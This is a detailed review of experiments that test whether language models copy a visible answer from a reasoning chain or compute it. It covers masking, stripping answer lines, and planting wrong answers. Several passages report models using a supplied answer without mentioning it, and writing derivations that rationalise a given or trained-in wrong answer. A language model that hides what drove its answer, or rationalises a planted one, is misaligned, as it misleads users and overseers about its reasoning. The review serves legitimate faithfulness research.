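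Reasoning seems to matter quite a lot, though. When the prompt's answer and reasoning were both wrong, correcting only the answer raised accuracy by 48.5 points, and correcting only the reasoning raised it by 33.3. Accuracy was about the same with a right answer and wrong reasoning (56.58%) as with a right solution whose answer was masked (57.85%).

The preference for the answer also differed greatly between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.56% with the right answer and wrong reasoning, but 25.32% with the wrong answer and right reasoning. The faster version of Grok 3 mini scored 55.06% and 51.90%, a difference of five problems.

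It's not clear that these prompts test whether the model follows a stated answer or the reasoning. Wu and colleagues don't mention removing the right answer from the correct reasoning. If they left it in, the prompt contained two competing answers, one stated separately and one inside the solution, and the test would show which one the model used.

The wrong answer in the prompt was also the one models tend to give without it. A model that answers 50 seconds to the thief problem may have copied that answer from the prompt or reached it on its own by missing the trick. Garcia avoids this ambiguity by adding wrong answers to ordinary GSM8K solutions, and finds that the largest model tested almost never follows them.

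The effect of including the original puzzle's solution in a prompt seems to depend heavily on how the prompt presents it. Yan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the original puzzle and its solution as an example before the altered problem, and the model's accuracy rose from 22.66% to 28.35%. When Wu and colleagues presented the same kind of material as the answer and reasoning for the altered problem, accuracy fell from 23.42% to 6.96%. An old answer in the prompt is evidently not enough by itself to mislead the model.

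### Warning models about the answer

In another test, Wu and colleagues gave all ten models the correct answer along with a warning. In the soft warning, they told the models that reference answers might be incorrect and asked them to reason independently. In the hard warning, they falsely told the models that the answers were incorrect.

Average accuracy across the ten models fell from 84.75% without a warning to about 57% with the soft warning and 27% with the hard warning. The models averaged 28.17% on the problem alone, so on average the hard warning removed the benefit of having the answer. DeepSeek-R1 was unusual in scoring 51.3% under the hard warning, compared with 23.4% on the problem alone. This is part of why Wu and colleagues still describe answer anchoring as tenacious.

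OpenAI's three models scored much lower than they did without seeing the answer. For example, o3 scored about 7% under the hard warning and 25.9% on the problem alone. The most likely explanation is that these models took the warning as true and avoided the correct answer. Their responses still depended on the supplied answer, but seeing it made them less likely to give it.

A high score under the hard warning is also ambiguous. DeepSeek-R1 might have been unable to ignore the answer, or it might have checked the answer, found it was right and rejected the warning, as a careful solver should.

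### Using the answer without mentioning it

Responses seldom mentioned that the prompt had given the answer outright. GPT-4o classified them as openly citing it in an average of 19.75% of cases, ranging from 6.96% for QwQ-32B to 39.87% for the faster Grok 3 mini.

Supplying the answer raised average accuracy by about 57 points. Even if models cited the answer only on problems they would otherwise have gotten wrong, they must have benefited from it without citing it on at least 37% of problems. This is good evidence that an explanation can leave out something that determined the result.

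The citation counts are weaker evidence that the models were hiding anything. GPT-4o was instructed to count a citation only if the response mentioned the answer before reasoning further. For the OpenAI and Gemini models, GPT-4o didn't have the full thinking, where the model might have mentioned the answer. Solving a problem also doesn't obviously require a model to say that the prompt already contained the solution.

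### Do the results show memorised answers?

Wu and colleagues base their case for answer anchoring on all these results together. Accuracy falls sharply when the answer in a complete solution is hidden. They argue that the solution should remain useful without its answer if models mainly followed familiar patterns of reasoning. Models also tend to favour a right answer over right reasoning, and they often use the answer without acknowledging it. From these results, they infer that models' memory is tied mainly to answers.

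But the answers were in the prompt, so a model could use them without having memorised them. Wu and colleagues chose RoR-Bench partly because its altered problems were unlikely to be in the training data. If a model has memorised anything about the thief problem, it is probably the original answer of 50 seconds. A model that accepts the 20 seconds given in the prompt is therefore relying on the prompt over any memory of the original answer.

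Testing this directly requires changing what the model remembers. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to associate particular multiple-choice questions with wrong answers, then asked the questions again and let the models reason. The models sometimes gave the wrong answer they had learned, and sometimes wrote reasoning that supported it. This is much closer to what Wu and colleagues mean by rationalisation, because the answer came from memory.

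The training changed answers less often in mathematics and logic than in other subjects, and less often in larger models than in smaller ones. Models that had learned to reason by imitating another model's reasoning chains were more susceptible than those trained by rewarding correct answers. Wang and colleagues' results are evidence that memorised answers can drive reasoning, but they suggest this is less common in mathematics. Their method creates an artificially strong memory, so it can't show how often this happens in normal use.

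### Do they show rationalisation?

The masking experiment provides little evidence about whether models normally rationalise, because the models wrote the solutions with the answer already available. Wu and colleagues did this deliberately, describing it as using post-hoc rationalisation to produce high-quality reasoning chains. A solution written to support a known answer may well be less useful once that answer is masked, but we can't infer from this how a model writes when it has to find the answer itself.

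*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) found that giving models the correct answer did not generally improve their reasoning. On GSM8K, the quality of the reasoning fell for all four models tested. Some of the 19-point loss from masking could therefore be due to weak solutions in which the answer filled gaps in the reasoning.

Solutions written with the answer known aren't always very different from those written without it. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, had Qwen2.5-3B explain 1,000 GSM8K problems with and without a private answer key. They then gave the model the first 10% of each explanation and made it answer immediately. With the key still in the prompt, the model answered correctly 99.7% of the time. Without the key in the prompt, it scored 12.6% on explanations written with the key and 11.3%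 on those written without it.

The explanations written with the key therefore revealed the answer barely earlier. But the key did affect the model's answers. When Shen and colleagues supplied a key that was off by one, accuracy fell from 78.2% without a key to 61.3%. Of the model's 387 incorrect responses, 272 ended with the key's wrong number. A model can evidently write what looks like an ordinary derivation that ends with the number it was told to reach.

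This result may not hold for RoR-Bench. Qwen2.5-3B could solve most of the GSM8K problems without help, so it could write a real derivation whether or not it had the answer key. The five models in the masking experiment solved only 28.61% of the altered problems on their own, so their solutions probably depended much more on knowing the answer in advance.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their findings come from one text-only benchmark and may not apply to other subjects or languages, and that supplying the answer with the problem is artificial. No one appears to have published a replication of their experiment or a reply to it, although DeepSeek-R1's score on the altered problems alone is close to the one Yan and colleagues found. A more informative experiment would use ordinary math problems and solutions that models wrote without seeing the answer. It would also compare masking the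 answer with masking other text, and prevent the models from reasoning again.

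## Removing the answer from a finished chain

Liu, Chen and colleagues, and Garcia all removed answers from solutions to ordinary benchmark problems, but their results differed widely. Accuracy fell by 60 percentage points in one model with 1.5 billion parameters and by about one point in another with 3 billion. Differences in what each method leaves in the chain explain much of this gap.

The table shows what the main methods do to the pencil problem, where 3 boxes of 12 pencils with 9 broken leave 27.

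| Method | What the chain might look like | What the model can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Mask every answer token | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 9 = ■. The answer is ■. | All the steps, and gaps showing where the answer goes |
| Strip the answer line | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 9 = 27. | All the steps, including 27 |
| Corrupt all numbers | 4 × 9 = 46. 46 − 11 = 19. The answer is 19. | The wording and the operations, plus a wrong answer to copy |
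| Mask all digits | ■ × ■■ = ■■. ■■ − ■ = ■■. The answer is ■■. | The wording and the operations |
| Cut before the first answer token | 3 × 12 = 36. | The earlier steps |

Corrupting every number replaces the correct answer, 27, with 19 instead of leaving its place empty. Researchers can also delete the answer tokens without marking the gap, so that no number follows "36 − 9 =".

A program has to find the answer before it can remove it, and studies differ on what counts as an occurrence. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), a study of chains passed from one model to another, treats an AIME answer as revealed once it appears as a standalone number anywhere in the chain. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) searches MATH chains for the answer in particular contexts, such as inside \boxed{} or after "the answer should be". The first rule counts the 27 in "36 − 9 = 27",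 but also any 27 that appears for another reason. The second doesn't count 27 until the model states that it is the answer.

### When only the answer is right

Liu used GSM8K problems that each model had already solved and prepared three versions of every chain:

- A: all the numbers are wrong, including the answer.
- B: the answer is right wherever it appears, and the other numbers are wrong.
- C: the chain is intact.

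To corrupt a number, Liu raised or lowered it by 30%, rounding the change down to a whole number but never below 1. So 27 becomes 19 or 35. Version B of the pencil chain might read "4 × 9 = 46. 46 − 11 = 27. The answer is 27." The model then had to complete the text after "####". The table gives percent accuracy, followed by the differences in percentage points.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
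|---|---|---|---|
| A: all numbers wrong | 7.9 | 11.7 | 3.7 |
| B: only the answer right | 100 | 99.1 | 58.0 |
| C: intact | 100 | 99.6 | 60.4 |
| Copy share (B − A) | 92.1 | 87.5 | 54.3 |
| Share of the steps (C − B) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

(Llama's differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

The two shares and the floor add up to the accuracy with an intact chain:

C = A + (B − A) + (C − B)

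For Qwen, this is 100 = 7.9 + 92.1 + 0. It answered every problem correctly when the chain contained nonsense arithmetic and the right answer. Correcting the arithmetic added 0 points, with a confidence interval extending up to 1.1 points. Llama's results were almost identical.

Gemma's copy share and its score with an intact chain are both smaller than the other models'. Dividing each copy share by the intact score gives about 92% for Qwen, 88% for Llama and 90% for Gemma. I put little weight on the Gemma figure, partly because its baselines conflict. Also, according to a footnote, including some excluded problems gives a copy share of at least 78.9 points in every case, which is impossible for Gemma because it scored 58.0% in version B.

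The pattern held in several other small models and settings. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, the copy share was 100 points for Qwen and 99.0 for Llama. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a copy share of 92.8 points on GSM8K, and its steps contributed 3.3 points. Training a small model to write longer chains evidently didn't make it rely much more on the steps at readout.

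Results varied more among larger models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the copy share was 94.0 points and the share of the steps was 5.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, they were 79.8 and 19.6. Corrupting the steps lowered the larger Llama's score by almost 20 points even though the correct answer was still visible, compared with less than one point for the 1B version. The larger model may have used the correct steps, or it may have detected that the wrong steps didn't lead to the stated answer. C − B doesn't separate these explanations because it includes both the help from correct steps and the harm from wrong ones. Liu tested only two models of this size and treats the results as preliminary.

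### Restoring the steps first

The steps look useless in the small models partly because the calculation restores the answer before the steps. B − A measures what the answer adds to a chain whose steps are wrong, and C − B measures what correct steps add once the answer is there. If a model already gets every problem right with the answer alone, restoring the steps can't raise its accuracy.

Restoring the steps first requires a chain with correct steps and no answer. Liu made these by cutting each chain just before the sentence where the answer first appeared. On average, about 79% of the chain remained. Liu excluded chains that kept less than 30% of their text or still revealed the answer.

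| What the model received (accuracy in %) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chain | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| All numbers wrong | 7.3 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Correct steps, cut before the answer | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| The same, plus a neutral closing sentence | 46.1 | 19.7 | 21.3 |

(The scores with all numbers wrong differ slightly from those above because this experiment used fewer problems.)

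Going from wrong numbers to correct steps raises Qwen from 7.3% to 39.9%. Adding the rest of the chain, with the answer, takes it to 100%. The same total now divides very differently:

100 = 7.3 + 32.6 (steps) + 60.1 (answer)

The steps contribute 32.6 points when they are counted before the answer and nothing when they are counted after it. Qwen can therefore make some use of correct steps, but they add nothing measurable once the answer is there. Neither order gives the true split, and a standard way to divide the total is to average over both, which credits the answer with about 76 points and the steps with about 16. This average seems less informative than the two separate results because it doesn't describe any chain that Qwen read.

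This comparison is also imperfect because the all-wrong chain ends with a wrong answer, while the cut-off chain ends without one. When Liu kept the steps correct but replaced the answer with a wrong number, Qwen scored 7.6%, about the same as when everything was wrong. Correct steps therefore help when the answer is missing, but hardly at all when a wrong answer has replaced it.

Solving the problems again from the question alone doesn't fully explain Qwen's 39.9%, since it got only 10.6% in the no-chain control. The 29-point difference is too large to be chance (p < 10⁻¹²). The corresponding gains were 16 points for Llama and 4 for Gemma.

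A chain that stops halfway also looks unfinished, which might lower a model's accuracy whatever the chain contains. To check this, Liu added a sentence with no mathematics, "The answer is determined by the steps above.", before the "####". This raised Qwen's score by 6 points and Llama's by only 1, so the unfinished format explains little of their loss. The format mattered much more for Gemma, whose accuracy rose from 5.8% to 21.3%.

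In 1% to 2% of the cut-off chains, the last number happened to equal the answer. Excluding these chains lowers Qwen's score only from 39.9% to 38.9%.

### How much work was left

Correct steps can help a model even if it follows little of the solution. Liu identified 237 cut-off problems where adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two numbers in the last remaining sentence gives the answer. Qwen solved 45.1% of these and 22.5% of the other 71.

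The counts in Liu's appendix show that 74–77% of all the cut-off problems, including those the models got wrong, were one operation away from the answer. Liu's discussion mistakenly gives this as the proportion of recovered problems, which was higher. Calculated from the reported accuracies, it was 107 of 123 for Qwen (87%), 36 of 38 for Llama (95%) and 14 of 17 for Gemma (82%).

Most of what the small models recovered was therefore close to finished. Liu sees some evidence of longer derivations in the remaining problems, since Qwen's 22.5% is above its 10.6% with no chain. I doubt that the rule separates the two groups well enough to show this. The pencil chain, for example, is cut off after "3 × 12 = 36". No two of the numbers 3, 12 and 36 combine to give 27, so the problem counts as needing several steps. But the question contains the 9, so the model only has to subtract it from 36. The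 10.6% is also an average over all the problems, and the 71 in this group might be easier or harder than the rest to answer from the question alone.

Qwen failed on more than half of the problems where the answer was only one operation away. It had solved all of these problems when it could write out its own chain. Here it had to produce the number straight after "####", so the failures reflect a limit on what it could calculate without writing the calculation down.

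### Masking answers in AIME chains

Chen and colleagues ran the test on much harder problems and a much larger model. All their masking results come from GPT-OSS-120B reading its own chains for AIME 2025 in forced-answer mode. Masking every occurrence of the correct answer lowered its score by 18.0 points, from 91.3% with intact chains to 73.3%.

One of their published chains helps explain why the loss wasn't larger. The problem, a difficult one from a competition, asks for the sum of all bases above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. The model works out that the base must be 21 or 49, writes "21+49 = 70", and then repeats 70 six more times as it checks the result and prepares to answer. Masking hides all seven occurrences but leaves "21+49 = ■", so the model could recover the answer with one easy addition.

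This also differs in an important way from Liu's cut, which removes the whole sentence containing the last calculation. The 18-point loss for GPT-OSS and the 60-point gap for the small Qwen don't measure the same thing. GPT-OSS is far larger, and it could keep working after "Thus, the answer is", which may explain some of its correct answers.

Chen and colleagues also masked all the letters in the chain, removed the question from the prompt, or did both. For each condition, the table shows the score with the answer visible and the score with it masked.

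| Other change | Answer visible (%) | Answer masked (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 73.3 | 18.0 |
| Letters masked | 96.0 | 68.1 | 27.9 |
| Question removed | 89.3 | 63.7 | 25.6 |
| Question removed, letters masked | 92.8 | 18.8 | 74.0 |

Masking the letters raised accuracy by 4.7 points when everything else stayed in place. Chen and colleagues conclude that the prose in a mathematical chain is redundant. That fits the results with the answer visible, where the model can find the number without reading any words. But when the answer was hidden, masking the letters lowered accuracy by 5.2 points if the model had the question and by 44.9 points if it didn't.

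The last figure makes sense because the chain about number bases opens by copying out the question. Removing the question from the prompt takes away little information while that copy is intact, but masking the letters destroys the copy too. Without the answer, the question or any words, GPT-OSS has only numbers and symbols, with no statement of what to find. As with the small Qwen, a part of the chain can look useless because another part supplies the same information.

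The 4.7-point gain amounts to about 14 more correct answers out of 300, and because each problem has ten chains, two problems could account for all of them. Deleting the letters instead of masking them lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. It therefore isn't clear that prose hurts the model's accuracy.

Chen and colleagues calculate accuracy from successful runs only. Some of the percentages, including 68.1%, can't come from exactly 300 runs, so a few runs must be missing. This could slightly inflate a condition's accuracy if damaged chains made runs more likely to fail.

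The answer was deleted only from chains whose letters had already been deleted, and this reduced accuracy from 90.0% to 58.7%. When the letters and answers were both masked instead, accuracy was 68.1%. A mask shows that something belongs after "21+49 =", whereas deletion leaves no sign of where the answer was. But deleting the letters also changes the layout more than masking them does, so the difference may not come entirely from how the answer was removed.

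Masking all the digits in the chain, which also masks the answer because AIME answers are whole numbers, reduced accuracy to 0%. Chen and colleagues take this as proof that numbers are essential, but the fair comparison is with the 73.3% that GPT-OSS scored when only the answer was missing. Masking the other numbers as well lowered accuracy by 73.3 points, which is strong evidence that GPT-OSS used other parts of the chain when the answer was missing.

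The 0% score is also lower than the 4% GPT-OSS got with no chain at all. The chain full of black squares may have lowered the model's accuracy, perhaps by leading it to continue the pattern and write a square instead of a number.

### Removing only the answer line

Garcia removed much less. If the last sentence of a GSM8K solution had the form "The answer is 72", a program replaced it with a neutral sentence and left the steps unchanged. The answer therefore still appears in any solution that writes out its last calculation, such as "48+24 = 72" in the problem about Natalia's clips.

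| Model and benchmark | With answer line (%) | Without answer line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B, GSM8K | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, GSM8K | 60.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 100 | 99.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B, GSM8K | 93.0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B, GSM8K | 96.0 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH | 69.0 | 54.0 |

These aren't all matched comparisons, because the number of problems varies between 100 and 1,000.

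Garcia argues that the 32B model's perfect score shows that it extracts its answer from the reasoning steps instead of an answer line. This is literally true because the last step is part of the reasoning, but the model could score 100% by copying 72 from that step. The score therefore shows that the model doesn't need a sentence announcing the answer, but not that it can finish a calculation whose result is missing.

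The 7B model stands out with the largest fall in the table, from 60.6% to 27.3%. The 60.6% figure comes from 1,000 problems. On the 300 problems that Garcia tested both ways, the model solved 197 (65.7%) with the answer line and about 82 (27.3%) without it. Garcia takes this as a sign that the model depended on the answer line for many problems.

Sign errors are a more likely explanation for most of the fall. In Garcia's 200-problem run with the same model, a similar fall disappeared once the grader ignored minus signs. The larger run's scores are close to Garcia's uncorrected scores and don't appear to include the correction. If the same errors were responsible, the 7B model usually found the right number but put a minus sign in front of it.

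The 96% for Qwen 2.5-3B is uncertain because two other tests by Garcia gave lower scores. In the second test, on 200 problems, the same model scored 58% without the answer line. In the third, on 500 problems, replacing the answer line with three different sentences gave 75%, 61% and 70%, compared with 95% for the full chain. (Garcia doesn't name the model beside that result, but the baselines match the 3B model.) Removing the answer line could therefore lower accuracy by anything from 1 to nearly 40 points, depending on the problems and the replacement sentence.

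The number usually still appears in the last calculation, so even the lower scores don't show that the model had lost access to it. The model might have failed to recognise which number was the answer, or the new sentence itself might have made it less accurate.

Some of Garcia's other results come closer to removing the answer altogether. On MATH, the box often holds the result of the last calculation, so removing it can remove the only statement of the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 15 points there. Garcia also wrote 150 commonsense problems with answers in words, such as "grateful", and put the answer in the last step. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 9% from the question alone, 35% with the chain minus its last step, and 82% with the full chain, so the earlier reasoning helped but did not make up for the missing answer.

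Garcia also tested the reverse by adding a line with the correct answer to the 60 synthetic problems whose chains don't restate it. Accuracy rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, which is still surprisingly low given that the chains now contained the answer. This suggests that a model this small doesn't reliably copy even a correct answer when the chain before it is hard to follow.

### Replacement sentences that caused errors

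Garcia first replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." This led Phi-3-mini to put a minus sign in front of 58 of its 100 answers, and Qwen 2.5-7B to do so for 94 of 100. Qwen's accuracy was 6%.

Taken at face value, that score would mean a 7B model can solve almost no problems without an answer line. But corrupting the last third of the chain then raised accuracy to 16%, which makes no sense as an effect on reasoning. According to Garcia, the corruption disturbed whatever in the replacement text was causing the sign errors.

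Garcia changed the sentence to "The calculation above gives the result." The same model's accuracy rose from 6% to 27.3%, though on a larger set of problems. Phi-3-mini's rose from 41% to 90%. Neither sentence contains information about the answer, so these differences can only come from the wording's effect on the models or from the change in problems. It isn't clear why an offer to verify a computation would make a model reverse the sign.

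Liu found a similar problem without removing anything. Adding a sentence with no numbers after an otherwise good chain lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 100% to 78.2%, although the correct answer was still in the chain. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy barely changed, going from 98.2% to 97.8%. In the cut-off chains, a neutral sentence had helped Qwen slightly.

A researcher who replaces the answer line therefore needs to test the replacement by adding it to a chain that still has its answer. If Qwen loses 22 points in that control, a 22-point loss after stripping is not evidence that it relied on the answer. Trying several replacement sentences also helps, as Garcia's range of 61% to 75% shows. It also helps to read the raw answers before interpreting the score, because an average hides patterns such as the 94 wrong signs.

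### Why multiple-choice results look different

Wang and Wei (2026) argue in the current version of their paper, *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Work at Probe Time?*, that copying a visible answer is not the main reason a finished chain helps. This sounds like the opposite of Liu's conclusion.

The experiments used three sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects and has up to ten options per question; LogiQA, which tests logic; and MedQA, which comes from medical licensing exams. Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GPT-4o-mini read the chains and had to reply with a single letter. On MMLU-Pro, reading a stronger model's chains raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.9% to 83.9%.

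A program searched the chains for phrases such as "the answer is" and "the correct option is" and deleted the sentences that contained them. The deleted sentences made up roughly 3–11% of the text. Accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets, and most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Wang and Wei's description doesn't make clear which chains they compared. They say in their general set-up that they removed the answer declarations from all chains before making any other change. If the complete chains had already lost these sentences, removing them again would have no effect. Presumably the comparison used the original chains.

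If it did, the result agrees quite well with Garcia's. Both removed the sentence that states the answer and left the reasoning that leads to it. Qwen 2.5-14B lost only 3 points on GSM8K in Garcia's test. In an example from Wang and Wei, the model has to find a probability, and the chain ends "1.3 - 0.9 = 0.4". The question lists 0.4 as option G, so the chain doesn't need to add that the answer is G.

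Wang and Wei then removed every occurrence of the correct answer's value, including those inside equations. This is much closer to masking. It caused what they describe as a moderate but consistent drop, and removing the option letters had a similar effect. Most of the chain's benefit remained. Replacing the correct value with one from another option caused a larger drop, though the models seldom chose that option.

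The task format probably explains much of the remaining difference from the small models on GSM8K. In a multiple-choice question, the correct answer is still among the options after it is removed from the chain, so the model only has to recognise which option fits. If the chain stops at "1.3 - 0.9 =", a rough estimate is enough to pick 0.4 from the list. A medical chain can describe a disease so well that the model doesn't need the name to choose the right option. On GSM8K, a model whose chain lacks the final subtraction has to produce the exact number without a list of options.

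Model size is likely to matter too. The models in Wang and Wei's answer-removal tests have at least 14 billion parameters where the size is known, while Liu's main models have 1 to 3 billion. Garcia compared Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on GSM8K, but removed only the answer line, so the answer usually remained in the last calculation. No experiment here compares small and large models on GSM8K after masking or deleting every answer token, so we can't say how much of the difference size explains. Garcia's commonsense problems suggest that the answer's format matters. They aren't mathematical either, but they asked for an answer in words, and the 3B model lost 47 points when the answer was removed.

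Wang and Wei used GSM8K and MATH-500 only in experiments that shuffled the text. In their appendix, they describe answer removal only as deleting the sentences that declare the answer, and the data table there lists only the multiple-choice sets. Their results therefore don't contradict Liu's finding about arithmetic.

Wang and Wei also removed progressively more text from the end of the multiple-choice chains. Accuracy fell gradually, in almost a straight line. If the last sentence had contained all the useful information, accuracy should have collapsed as soon as that sentence was removed, so they infer that the useful information is spread throughout the chain.

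Accuracy may decline gradually on each problem as its chain is cut, but the average can also fall smoothly when each problem changes abruptly. One chain may settle the question in its second sentence and another in its tenth, so cutting from the end would remove the decisive sentence at a different point in each. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to follow individual problems and record where the answer becomes available. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) finds that, on mathematical benchmarks, accuracy after a cut rises in step with the share of chains whose remaining text already states the answer.

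## Putting a wrong answer in the chain

When a researcher removes the answer from a chain, it is often unclear why accuracy fell or held up. Planting a wrong answer is more informative because the source of the model's reply can be identified. Suppose the pencil chain ends with "The answer is 31". If the model replies 31, it took the number from that line. If it replies 27, it did not use the line, and if it replies 12, the edit probably disrupted it.

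The followed-wrong rate is the share of trials in which the model gives the planted answer. It needs a baseline, since a model might make the same mistake without the planted answer. In one of Garcia's checks, the model gave the wrong number on 32 of 100 problems with a planted line, and on none with a neutral sentence in the same place. The planted number should also differ from the result of a likely mistake. Planting 36 in the pencil chain would be a poor test, because a model that forgot the last subtraction would also reply 36.

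The test is less informative when the model answers correctly. The correct answer, 27, still appears in the last step, so the model could have copied it from there. To show that the model calculated the answer, a researcher also has to replace the 27 in the steps.

### A wrong line after correct steps

Garcia took correct GSM8K solutions, kept the steps unchanged, and replaced the closing sentence with one that stated a wrong answer. Some runs used the standard closing sentence, and others used what Garcia calls a stronger conflicting ending. The table shows the models' replies, in percent.

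| Model | Planted ending | Right answer | Planted answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Unclear | 28 | 63 | 9 |
| Phi-3-mini | Stronger | 0 | 47 | 53 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Standard | 41 | 59 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Stronger | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | Stronger | 2 | 98 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Standard | 2 | 98 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Stronger | 27 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Stronger | 52 | 48 | 0 |
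| Qwen 2.5-14B | Standard | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Standard | 39 | 30 | 31 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Standard | 94 | 1 | 5 |

It is tempting to read this as a simple trend in which bigger models resist and smaller ones don't. But the ending matters a great deal. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the planted answer 59% of the time with one ending and every time with the other. Qwen 2.5-3B went from 63% in the main test to 87% in a separate run with the stronger ending. (Garcia's descriptions of the main 3B run disagree about which ending it used.)

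Comparisons within one family and one format are safer. With the standard ending, the rate for Qwen 2.5 fell from 59% at 7 billion parameters to 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. With the stronger ending, the rate for Qwen3 fell from 73% at 8 billion to 48% at 14 billion. So resistance probably grows with size above 7 billion parameters, though there is no sign of a decline in the rate between 3 and 7 billion. Size is still a poor predictor across families, since the three models with about 14 billion parameters range from 6% to 48%.

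The 100% figure depends on ignoring minus signs, as Garcia did for that model's other scores. With exact matching, it would be 30%. The conclusion changes little, because all 200 replies contained the planted number, with or without a minus sign, and none was correct under either rule.

Phi-4's results show why the followed-wrong rate should be read alongside accuracy. The model gave the planted answer in only 30% of trials, but its accuracy was 39%, compared with 85% when the closing line was right. In nearly a third of trials it gave a number that was neither planted nor correct, so copying doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy.

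Qwen 2.5-3B often gave the planted wrong answer even on problems it could solve from the steps. In Garcia's 200-problem run, it got 58% right with no answer line, and it gave the planted answer 87% of the time when a wrong line was added in the stronger format. It must therefore have done both on at least 45% of the problems, so an inability to use the steps can't explain those errors.

The model may have copied the right answer from the last step instead of calculating it, but either way it had access to that answer and gave a different one.

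The effect also appears when the model wrote the chain itself. Qwen 2.5-3B wrote solutions to 300 problems and got 147 right. Garcia then returned those 147 chains to the model with a wrong answer line at the end, and it followed the line 69% of the time. The difference from 63% is well within chance (p = 0.24). The model had just solved these problems using the same steps, so difficulty in understanding the solution can't explain much of the result.

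On Garcia's commonsense problems, where the answers aren't numbers, Qwen 2.5-3B also followed the line with the wrong answer 76% of the time, and the 7B model did so 66% of the time.

### Crossing the steps with the answer line

In another experiment, Garcia combined right and wrong steps with right and wrong answer lines. Each combination used 300 problems for Qwen 2.5-3B and 150 for Qwen3-8B. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the followed-wrong rate in brackets.

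| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Right | 95 | 98.7 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 (56) | 35.3 (64.7) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 (95) | 4.7 (92.0) |

Putting a correct answer line in a chain with wrong steps restores accuracy almost completely, but a chain with correct steps and a wrong answer line leads to a correct reply less than half the time. Garcia concludes that the reply depends mainly on the answer line and much less on the quality of the steps, which makes a difference of 1 to 5 points.

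That range comes only from the chains with a right answer line, where accuracy is already near its ceiling. With a wrong line, correct steps raise accuracy by 38 points for the 3B model and 31 for the 8B model. Garcia had set out in advance what each theory predicted. If the answer line dominated, accuracy with a wrong line should have been about the same whether or not the steps were correct, and it wasn't. The results fit a weaker claim, that both matter and the model usually follows the line when they conflict. Wu and colleagues found a similar mixture in their conflict conditions, which used much larger models and harder problems.

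The model could have scored even the 38 points by copying the right answer from the last calculation, without following the steps. The experiment therefore tests which of two places the model copies from as much as whether it copies or reasons.

### Leaving no right answer to copy

Liu removed that ambiguity by keeping the earlier steps correct and replacing every occurrence of the right answer with the same wrong number. The pencil chain might then read "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 9 = 19. The answer is 19." A model has to do the subtraction itself to give the correct answer, 27.

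| Reply (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Planted answer | 92.4 | 91.1 | 57.4 |
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.5 | 41.6 |

Qwen scored 39.9% when the chain stopped before the answer, so it could finish some of these calculations when there was no number to copy. Liu says copying takes precedence over completing the calculation, but leaves open whether the visible number suppresses the calculation or the model never starts it.

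In a second test, Liu left the right answer in place and added a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is 45." after it. The earlier steps in these chains were apparently shuffled, though shuffling alone barely lowered accuracy. Liu decided beforehand that if the models copied the wrong number more than 70% of the time, that would rule out the idea that they mainly look for the correct answer. When the added number was one away from the right answer, Qwen copied it 94.9% of the time and Llama 94.7%. When it was a random number with the same number of digits, the rates were 88.1% and 87.2%. The models seem slightly more likely to copy a number that is nearly right.

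Gemma behaved differently, copying the added number only 12–19% of the time on the 196 problems where it passed the check with an unedited chain. When the right number was missing, it had copied the wrong one in 57.4% of cases. These results come from different sets of problems, but they suggest that Gemma is more easily misled when the right number isn't in the chain.

The wording around the number also mattered. Liu added the same wrong number in four ways and counted how often the models repeated it.

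| What follows the correct chain | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Llama-3.2-1B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence stating that it is the answer | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| A correction, "actually it should be" the number | 77.0 | 84.6 |
| The number alone | 44.8 | 26.0 |
| "Note:" and the number | 20.6 | 33.9 |

The models mostly copy a number that the text presents as the answer, though a bare number still misleads them fairly often. If they simply copied the last number, all four rows would be about the same.

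When Liu presented an intermediate result as the answer, as if the pencil chain ended with "The answer is 36," Qwen copied it 86% of the time. Llama copied it only 25% of the time and usually gave the right answer. Llama may have some way of ruling out numbers the chain has already used for something else, but Qwen shows little sign of one.

The larger models copied the added wrong answer much less often. Qwen2.5-7B repeated it 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B between 4.5% and 31.7%, depending on the type of number. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning still repeated it 70.6% of the time.

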